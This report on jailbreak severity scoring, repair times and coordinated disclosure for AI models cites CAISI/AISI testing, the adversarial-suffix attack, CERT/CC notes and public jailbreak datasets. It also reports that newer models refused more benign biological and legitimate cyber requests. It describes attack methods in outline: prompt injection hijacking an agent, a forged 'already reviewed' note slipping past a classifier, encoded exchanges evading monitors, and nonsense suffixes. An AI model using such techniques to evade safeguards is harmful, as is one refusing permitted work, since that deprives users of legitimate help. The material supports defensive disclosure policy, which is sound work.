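In June, Anthropic and the government had no common way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft in July, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
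- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. This refers to skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

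The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a combination with other known jailbreaks, and the lack of a near-term mitigation.

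The ban on lowering a score partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers play down their own failures, but a developer that wanted a low score could still give low marks on the axes.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in very widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Presumably the ban on lowering a score applies only within one assessment, since a new assessment can come out lower.

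Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain, going by Anthropic's account of its tests. Anthropic wrote the scale just after losing an argument with the government on this point, so the scale unsurprisingly supports its position. The principle is still sound, because blocking a request protects nobody if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it also makes each developer's duty depend on its rivals, because a jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 without any repair once another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

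CNAS's proposal would also score "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an automated task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a draft very like Anthropic's that scores four components from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

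### When a slow repair makes a flaw more severe

Tying deadlines to severity on the CJS scale could give developers less time when a repair is slow. Suppose a jailbreak is rated medium, and the developer expects to need four months of retraining to stop it. The lack of a quick mitigation is a reason to raise the rating to high. If the finder used the deadlines that Anthropic will apply to other people's software, the higher rating would cut the developer's time from 45 days to 30. Under Mindgard's policy, the same slow retraining would be grounds for up to 30 extra days.

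Both responses make sense if one applies to an earlier deadline for the warning and the interim block, and the other to a later deadline for publishing the method. Publishing the method while the jailbreak still worked would raise the severity, because its discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum.

The claim that a flaw has no near-term mitigation also needs checking. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after it received the order, and any developer of a hosted model can do the same. "No mitigation" therefore means none that the developer is willing to use. The developer may have good reason to be unwilling, because few jailbreaks justify cutting off millions of people. But a developer that asks for more time on this ground should explain which partial measures it has considered, such as restricting the affected feature to verified users, and why it rejected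 them.

### The open reporting programme

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects. The programme doesn't pay, unlike Anthropic's biology bounty, which requires an NDA.

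Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of danger does, since a biological jailbreak could be at least as harmful. After the shutdown, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports about cyberattacks. The lasting danger of biological answers is some reason for extra secrecy, but it doesn't explain why a researcher may warn a second developer about a cyber jailbreak when it is unclear whether they may do so for a biological one.

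The programme has no stated disclosure window, so "coordinated" could mean two weeks or a year, and Anthropic and a researcher who disagree about the timing have no published deadline to refer to. Anthropic has promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start work immediately on preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It has not set a deadline for finishing that work or said when it will start work on less severe reports.

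Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from the programme since July, such as the number of reports, their CJS levels or how long fixes took. Participants can publish their own dates once the timing is settled, so the first figures may well come from them.

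## Fixes made while government testers were still at work

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards by agreement with the companies. They see parts of the systems that customers never see, and they report flaws directly to the engineers who can repair them. These repairs are therefore close to the fastest a developer can manage. Most of the public information comes from the companies, which give few dates.

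### One business day for ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent visits websites and operates a computer on its user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI learn how OpenAI had built the agent, and CAISI later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

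CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections would block them. It then got past those protections by adding a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI or anyone else. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI is part of, refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

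This attack was probably easier to fix than most jailbreaks. It depended on two conventional software flaws as well as the prompt injection, so OpenAI could have stopped it by fixing those flaws, without making the model better at resisting hijacking. OpenAI doesn't specify which part it changed.

OpenAI made this public on 12 September 2025. It dates the collaboration to July. If CAISI made its report that month, publication came 43 to 73 days later, and nearly all of that time was after the fix.

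The security company Aurascape (2025) reported another flaw in the same product and waited longer for the repair. On 4 August 2025, it told OpenAI about a way to manipulate the temporary machine that serves a single user's session, which could have let users bypass safeguards. By Aurascape's account, OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks. OpenAI may have taken longer because the flaw didn't affect customer data and was less urgent, not because the report came from a private company.

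### A summer of biological testing

AISI's work with OpenAI lasted much longer. It began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that AISI could attack the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

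The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to some by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining classifiers. One set of flaws let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration, which can be quick because the classifiers may already work well.

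OpenAI doesn't date the individual repairs, but reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one. AISI's assessment is more informative than a count of closed reports because AISI attacked the repaired system as well as checking old prompts.

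Anthropic gave both government bodies similar access, including live classifier scores, and was in daily contact with them during critical phases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two different kinds of repair. In one case, testers found that they could get material past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. In the other, testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic decided a patch would be inadequate and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness.

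Anthropic gives no dates for either repair. Sixty days might be more than enough for the first and too short for the second, though the developer could still block the reported version of the second flaw while it rebuilt the system.

### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

By the end of 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The time also varied by subject, from 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse.

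In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration worked because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem.

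For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system in response. AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy the monitor enforced, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published on 9 July, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but those AISI found appeared to leave the model as capable as before.

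OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI found by launch, but it gives no date for any report or repair. It says AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Each new round tested the strengthened system, and AISI bypassed its safeguards every time. OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI also retried its earlier jailbreaks.

Slightly better dates are available for four private testing organisations that also worked on GPT-5.6. Their access began on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch on 9 July. By OpenAI's account, therefore, no repair took more than 36 days. Most repairs probably took less time, since the testers can't have found everything on the first day.

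OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically and measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0 per cent, which fell to zero after further mitigations. OpenAI judged this repair effective using its own test, but it published the success rates before and after the repair, which it did not do for AISI's jailbreaks.

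On launch day, the public learned that universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 had existed and that others probably still did, but not how to perform one. This is close to the split suggested earlier for 0DIN and HiddenLayer, except that OpenAI chose to make the announcement itself. The NDA in its biology bounty forbids independent researchers from making such an announcement.

### From blocking a prompt to retraining a model

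Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre still considered how to mitigate a newly discovered weakness an open research question. Developers have several methods, but the quick ones generally leave more of the weakness exploitable.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared some of these fixes directly and tested how much a defender could learn from one example of a jailbreak. They used six known jailbreaking strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights. A classifier checked requests before they reached each model. The defender saw one or more successful examples of each strategy, then used another language model to write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same kind and on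 altered versions that the defender had not seen. They also counted how many harmless requests the system refused, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

The fastest repair is to block the known prompt. A developer can do this within hours, and an exact match will wrongly block almost nobody, but an attacker may get around it by changing a few words. The developer can instead widen the filter to catch a pattern of text. Peng and colleagues had a language model write such patterns and check them against harmless prompts. After one example of each attack strategy, the filters cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did noticeably worse on altered versions of those attacks. A broader pattern also blocks more harmless text, such as a security article that quotes the jailbreak.

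Changing the model's instructions takes slightly longer, because the developer has to check how the new wording affects other conversations. In the experiment, the defender added a short passage to the end of each user's prompt and refined it until it stopped the known attack without spoiling similar harmless requests. This worked better than the pattern filters or the retrained classifier when the defender had no imitations to learn from, but it improved very little with imitations. The drawbacks can affect many users, since every request now carries a warning meant for a few attackers. The method also relies on the model following instructions, which many jailbreaks undermine.

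Retraining a classifier on the imitations gave the best results. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent for familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent for altered ones. Across both kinds, an average of 12 per cent of attacks succeeded when the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used all the imitations.

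Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate at the previous level. They acknowledge that it probably also helped to train the classifier on harmless conversations from WildChat, the collection they used to measure refusals. A developer's real customers may have more harmless requests refused, as programmers did with the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5.

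The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a developer can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples, but it doesn't show that the class will stay blocked. The researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, so nobody was studying the new defence to find a way past it. They also assumed that the developer would notice the first jailbreak, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage.

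OpenAI has since adopted much of this approach. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and the company now tests its safeguards against systematic variations of known jailbreaks. It hasn't published how long the programme takes to deal with a report.

Retraining the model is slowest, and the improvement usually reaches users as part of a new model. OpenAI published its next major safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September, 56 days after the one for GPT-5.6. With the outer safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which makes the older figure lower than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI also drew half the prompts from an attacking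 model that it had kept out of training, so Astra had not simply memorised them.

Astra's training appears to have made it refuse more benign biological requests. Its refusal rate for these rose from 1.1 per cent to 2.2 per cent, while its rate of unsafe responses to the most severe biological requests fell from 5.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent. SecureBio, an outside testing organisation, tested the model together with its safeguards and found a larger increase in refusals of benign biological requests, from 1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7 per cent with Astra. Astra was a new model with many other changes, so the jailbreak training may not explain all of the increase.

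### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 80 per cent of the time before a repair and 2 per cent afterwards. The developer has removed 97.5 per cent of the successes and could reasonably call that a great improvement. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The table compares this repair with other possible outcomes. Two rows apply the average reductions from Peng and colleagues to the same starting rate of 80 per cent. These rows are only illustrative, since the averages covered many attacks with different starting rates.

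| Situation | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 50 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 80% | 40 | Practically 100% |
| Altered attack, after a 93.6% reduction | 5.1% | 2.6 | 93% |
| After the repair in the example | 2% | 1 | 64% |
| Familiar attack, after a 99.6% reduction | 0.32% | 0.16 | 15% |
| A stricter target | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

A developer and a researcher who agree that the window closes "when the flaw is fixed" could therefore disagree about all but the first row. They need to agree on a success rate and on how many attempts the tester will make. Confirming the 1 per cent threshold suggested earlier for 0DIN took 299 attempts without a success, and the stricter target in the table would take about 3,000 for the same confidence. OpenAI already uses a measure of this kind in some tests, which the model passes only if it gives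 no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and change the wording. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the table shows. Monitoring, however, lowers the attacker's chances. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, an attacker with a 2 per cent chance per attempt has only an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once per account, and has to keep opening new accounts.

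The agreement should also define what counts as an attempt. In biology, one answer may be enough to do harm, although OpenAI thinks a real attacker would usually need repeated help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges. A safeguard that stops few single exchanges can still be effective on tasks that long. If it independently stopped 5 per cent of exchanges, an attacker would complete a 100-exchange task less than once in a hundred tries. But AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks, so a developer can't rely on this calculation without also testing complete tasks.

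The right threshold depends on what the attacker gains from one success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The median run cost $168. Even if each jailbreak attempt cost as much as a full run, 50 attempts would cost $8,400. That price alone would not deter a serious criminal. The simulation had no human defenders, though, so a real company might have stopped the attack.

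### Whether the repairs last

A fix may stop working when the developer replaces the model, so OpenAI retries old jailbreaks on new models, a practice called regression testing. In September, it found that neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of known attacks enabled GPT-6 Astra to produce a qualifying exploit on a standard benchmark. A search for new techniques found more jailbreaks. OpenAI mitigated those and was still testing the mitigations when it published these results.

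The four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even with some inside access. This looks like progress since July. But AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round, and OpenAI's account of the jailbreak tests on Astra doesn't include a comparable round by AISI or CAISI. A clean result from AISI would be much more persuasive, because AISI has already shown it can find what OpenAI's safeguards miss.

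The improvement partly reversed two months later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. It also tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests because the new models were better at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter limits block some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

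A researcher who agreed to wait until a jailbreak was fixed before publishing should therefore ask which model the developer tested and whether a newer one has come out since.

### What other researchers can expect

These cases show that a developer can sometimes repair a serious flaw in a day and deal with a batch of jailbreaks in about five weeks. Other researchers shouldn't expect the same speed for every report, because the government testers had several advantages.

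CAISI and AISI had direct contact with developers, so they didn't have to persuade a stranger reading a general inbox that their report was real, which has been difficult for some outsiders. Their inside access also helps with the repair, because a tester who can see the classifier's labels and the monitor's reasoning can tell the developer which layer failed. An outsider may have only a prompt and a screenshot, which leaves the developer to reproduce the jailbreak and find the cause.

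The same access makes "within hours" hard to interpret. Real attackers don't see the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI bans accounts that behave suspiciously, so most would presumably need much longer than AISI did. But some attackers have months and can share what they learn. AISI's figures are more useful for comparing successive models under similar conditions than for predicting when a criminal will break one.

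OpenAI also had a commercial reason to finish the GPT-5.6 repairs before launch. It could have delayed the release if they weren't ready, so the launch date put pressure on its engineers much as a disclosure deadline would. A researcher who reports a jailbreak when the model is already earning money and the next launch is months away can't rely on that pressure. This is a reason to give outside researchers a fixed disclosure deadline, even though the government testers seem to have managed without one.

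The published repair times come from parties that benefit from a good result. OpenAI wants customers to trust its products, and it chose which cases to describe. Aurascape wants to be known for responsible work with a major AI company. OpenAI did include some unflattering information, reporting that AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round and expected to do so again. But while OpenAI says it fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaw in a day, it gives no precise repair time for any of AISI's jailbreaks.

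AISI could fill much of that gap by publishing, for each round, when it reported a jailbreak, when it received the repaired system, and how often the original jailbreak worked on that system.

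## Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models

CAISI and AISI report to each developer separately, so a repair only has to fit one company's timetable. But when a jailbreak works on several developers' models, some companies may block it months before others do. The finder has to contact all of them and then choose a publication date that is unlikely to suit everyone.

### The 2023 suffix attack

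Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that software could write jailbreaks that transfer from one model to another. Their program added a suffix, a string of text that looks mostly like nonsense, to a request that a model would normally refuse. It altered the suffix piece by piece, keeping the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. This method needs access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran the program on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small models that anyone can download. They looked for suffixes that worked on 25 harmful requests and several of these models at once. Then they tried these suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

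The table shows how often each commercial model made a reasonable attempt to answer 388 new harmful requests.

| Model | Developer | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

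The PaLM 2 figures probably make the attack look stronger than it was, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of eight answers complied. GPT-3.5 may have resisted the attack poorly because Vicuna's makers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the two models unusually alike. Even so, the same report described an urgent problem for GPT-3.5 and a very minor one for Claude 2, so deadlines based on severity would have been different for their developers.

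Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their preliminary results before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods "earlier in the week". The paper came out on Thursday 27 July, so those three companies probably had about three days' notice. The researchers withheld some suffixes to limit misuse but released the code that produces them, so anyone with the skill and a suitable computer could make more.

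At least one of the printed strings still worked on ChatGPT on publication day, when Willison (2023) tried it and described the result in a blog post, *27th July 2023*. By the time WIRED covered the attack in August, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the published examples, but none of them could block such attacks in general. Schneier (2023) wrote in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI could patch the printed example, but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent WIRED new strings that still worked on ChatGPT.

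In December 2023, Kolter demonstrated the method to an audience in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to hotwire a car, then complied on the first attempt when Kolter added a suffix. He said the attack worked about half the time on GPT-3.5 and was harder on GPT-4. Anthropic seemed to have extended Claude 2's defence to Claude 1, although Kolter's team could still get past it with some manual work.

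The companies blocked the strings printed in the report within weeks at most, but the method still worked on one of OpenAI's models more than four months after publication. A researcher who asks several developers whether they have "fixed" a jailbreak therefore needs to specify whether the question is about the string or the method, because companies may otherwise answer different questions.

### CERT/CC's fifty days

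CERT/CC handled a similar problem through its formal process. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on most of the leading chatbots. One uses fictional scenarios, and the other begins by asking the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April, the day after HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry.

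| Developer | CERT/CC's notice | Days before publication | Reply printed in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but it has no entry showing whether or when CERT/CC contacted Microsoft.

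The first five developers got slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, and X got about a third as much time as they did. If each company had received its own 60 days, the deadlines would have been 5 May, 17 May and 7 June. CERT/CC could have waited until 7 June for everyone, but that would have given the first five 93 days.

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first technique but also includes it among the services the technique affects. CERT/CC also wrote in the note that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it recorded having received no statement from six of the seven vendors listed.

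Some companies may have made fixes without sending a statement for publication. The note gives no repair dates and no success rates before or after any change, so outsiders can't tell whether 50 days was enough for OpenAI or 17 was too few for X. CERT/CC limited the harm from publishing too early by describing each technique in only a few sentences and leaving out working prompts. Attackers who read the note would still have had to work out the details to target a developer that was unprotected on 25 April. CERT/CC also judged both jailbreaks to be low severity on their own.

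### How long a public jailbreak keeps working

Available measurements suggest that many public jailbreaks keep working for months. If they stopped working within days, publishing them before every developer is ready would matter much less.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them had success rates of 95 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People could find the oldest of these five online for more than 240 days, though the researchers did not test it throughout that period.

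After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts the researchers tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But small changes in wording undid part of this improvement. The most effective prompts still succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time, and this rose to 77.8 per cent when the researchers changed 5 per cent of the words and 85.7 per cent when they changed 10 per cent. In a 500-word prompt, 10 per cent is 50 words, which a person could change in a few minutes.

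Two other tests found that OpenAI's updates weakened known jailbreaks. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023 and found that hand-written jailbreaks became less effective. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a range of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one became less effective from 16 February, which the researchers attribute to an update. They add that developers often improve safeguards without mentioning it in release notes, so a finder may have to keep testing to learn when a flaw has been fixed.

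*All in How You Ask for It* could compare model versions because OpenAI still offered the older ones. A business that had built a product on the March version would have kept that version's weaker safeguards. A publication date based on when the developer fixes its newest model can therefore leave customers on older versions exposed.

A jailbreak that one company has patched can also still work on another company's model. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Kela had succeeded with an old, well-known role-play jailbreak called Grandma against Qwen 2.5-VL, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meanwhile, OpenAI had patched many of the jailbreaks that once worked on ChatGPT. Developers could test new models against every published jailbreak before release, but evidently some don't, or don't act on the results.

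Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly the jailbreaks in circulation change. They trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month data set and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent. That share is still small, which suggests that most people were sharing variations on familiar techniques. Knowledge of one technique is therefore probably useful to a developer for a long time. But the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they measured whether it recognised a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak would have worked.

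Studies of public prompts also miss the jailbreaks that people keep secret. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2026 that some finders hoard new methods so that they can use them before AI companies close the loophole. Those jailbreaks may last longer than any in these data sets.

All these data sets are old by AI standards. Even Piet and colleagues, who published in 2025, used data from 2023. OpenAI now retries old jailbreaks on its new models, which should reduce how long they keep working, at least on OpenAI's products. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test across several developers' current models, though it would need only a fixed set of prompts and a monthly check.

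### Ready on day 5, day 40 and day 100

Suppose a researcher tells three developers about the same universal jailbreak on the same day. Developer A can block it on day 5, B on day 40 and C on day 100. The researcher could publish everything on day 60, wait for C, or publish in stages. To publish in stages, the researcher would announce on day 60 that the jailbreak exists and name the models it still affects, then outline the method on day 100 and keep the working prompts private.

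| Plan | Method becomes public | Days C is exposed to a public method | C's customers learn of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty-day window | Day 60 | 40 | Day 60 |
| Wait for the slowest | Day 100 | 0 | Day 100 |
| Staged publication | Day 100, in outline | 0 | Day 60 |

The sixty-day window works well for A and B, whose repairs have been in place for 55 and 20 days when the method is published. It works very badly for C, because anyone can use the jailbreak on its model for the next 40 days.

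The deadline might make C work faster, however. Suppose it leads C to finish on day 70 instead of day 100. The jailbreak then works on C's model for 60 days while it is private and 10 days while it is public, compared with 100 private days if the researcher waits. If a public day is k times as dangerous as a private one, the deadline reduces the total danger when

60 + 10k < 100

or when k is less than 4. For a prompt that anyone can copy and paste, k is surely much larger.

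Waiting for C avoids that danger as long as the jailbreak stays secret. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody else finds and publishes it, the chance that it stays secret is about 55 per cent to day 60 and 37 per cent to day 100. C also has no reason to hurry, and A's researchers can't write about a flaw that A fixed three months earlier.

Staged publication carries the same risk of a leak but gives C's customers 40 more days of warning. The researcher should set a final date for the outline, perhaps day 120, in case C never finishes.

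Naming C in the day-60 notice as the only developer still affected would show attackers where to concentrate, but if the notice names nobody, C's customers won't know that they need to act. A and B would also want to reassure their own customers, which would let everybody work out that the remaining developer was C. Naming C is probably less harmful, since attackers would still lack the method and C's customers could add filters or use another model for sensitive work.

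The first repair can also reveal the jailbreak. When A's new classifier goes live on day 5, anyone already using the jailbreak notices that it has stopped working and has a reason to try it on B's and C's models. People who don't know the method learn much less, unless A also releases updated weights that they can compare with the old ones.

A paper or blog post about the repair is more dangerous, because explaining exactly what the new defence stops partly explains the attack. A should therefore keep the details private until the agreed date, even though its own model is safe. Waiting is a sacrifice for a company that wants credit for a quick repair, so the agreement could let A announce on day 5 that it has improved its safeguards, without mentioning the jailbreak, and publish its repair time later with everyone else's.

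A could help more by giving B and C the examples it used to retrain its classifier. C might then not need 100 days. But a company benefits from being the only one with a working safeguard, and C may not want to admit to a rival that it has fallen behind.

### Getting the report to everyone

CERT/CC's first and last notices in the 2025 case were 33 days apart. Reporting a jailbreak to several companies separately is likely to create similar gaps, because each company has its own form, rules and address.

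*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a proposal by 34 authors to deal with this. Researchers would fill in one standard report, including how often the flaw appears, and developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected organisation, from model developers to the makers of apps that use the models.

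The center would also set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws and help handle requests for extensions. This would take the decision away from the finder, who may want publicity, and the developers, who may want to keep the flaw secret. The center would still have to choose among the three plans above, and the announcement gives no standard length for the period or rule for a slow developer.

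According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the team was discussing a pilot of the center with partners that April. There is no sign that the center has since opened. Longpre complained in the same article that people who find flaws either email the developer, where the report disappears, or post on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

The reporting form has made more progress. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, lets a finder describe a flaw once and send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. It suggests recipients based on the list of affected models, and the finder chooses who gets the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

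Their survey of 12 existing systems shows the need for it. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first. The team also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the flaw could plausibly affect them too.

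FLARE-AI could have closed most of the 33-day gap in CERT/CC's case, but it can't make C finish before day 100. There is also little evidence yet about its use. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps recipients deal with them faster.

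Developers also have a separate arrangement for warning each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes an early pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced a formal agreement, signed by all the forum's member companies, to share information about jailbreaks and other flaws, threats to the models, and dangerous new capabilities. The forum had already helped with advance warnings, for example by helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic was about to publish research on several jailbreaks.

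In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Such sharing could let one developer help another repair its model faster, and the forum has legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. But the update doesn't state how many jailbreaks members shared, how soon they shared them, or whether anybody repaired a model faster as a result.

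The agreement is also voluntary and covers only members. If C were outside the forum, A and B could discuss the jailbreak there without C knowing. The forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies. Until that sharing works, a finder can't assume that a report to one member will reach every affected developer, and should contact outside developers directly or through CERT/CC.

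### Publishing with no notice

Many machine-learning researchers have traditionally published attacks without telling the people who developed or used the affected algorithms. Spring and colleagues called this the field's "zero notification paradigm" in 2020 and predicted that it would conflict with the security world's custom of coordinated disclosure if a machine-learning flaw turned up in a widely used product.

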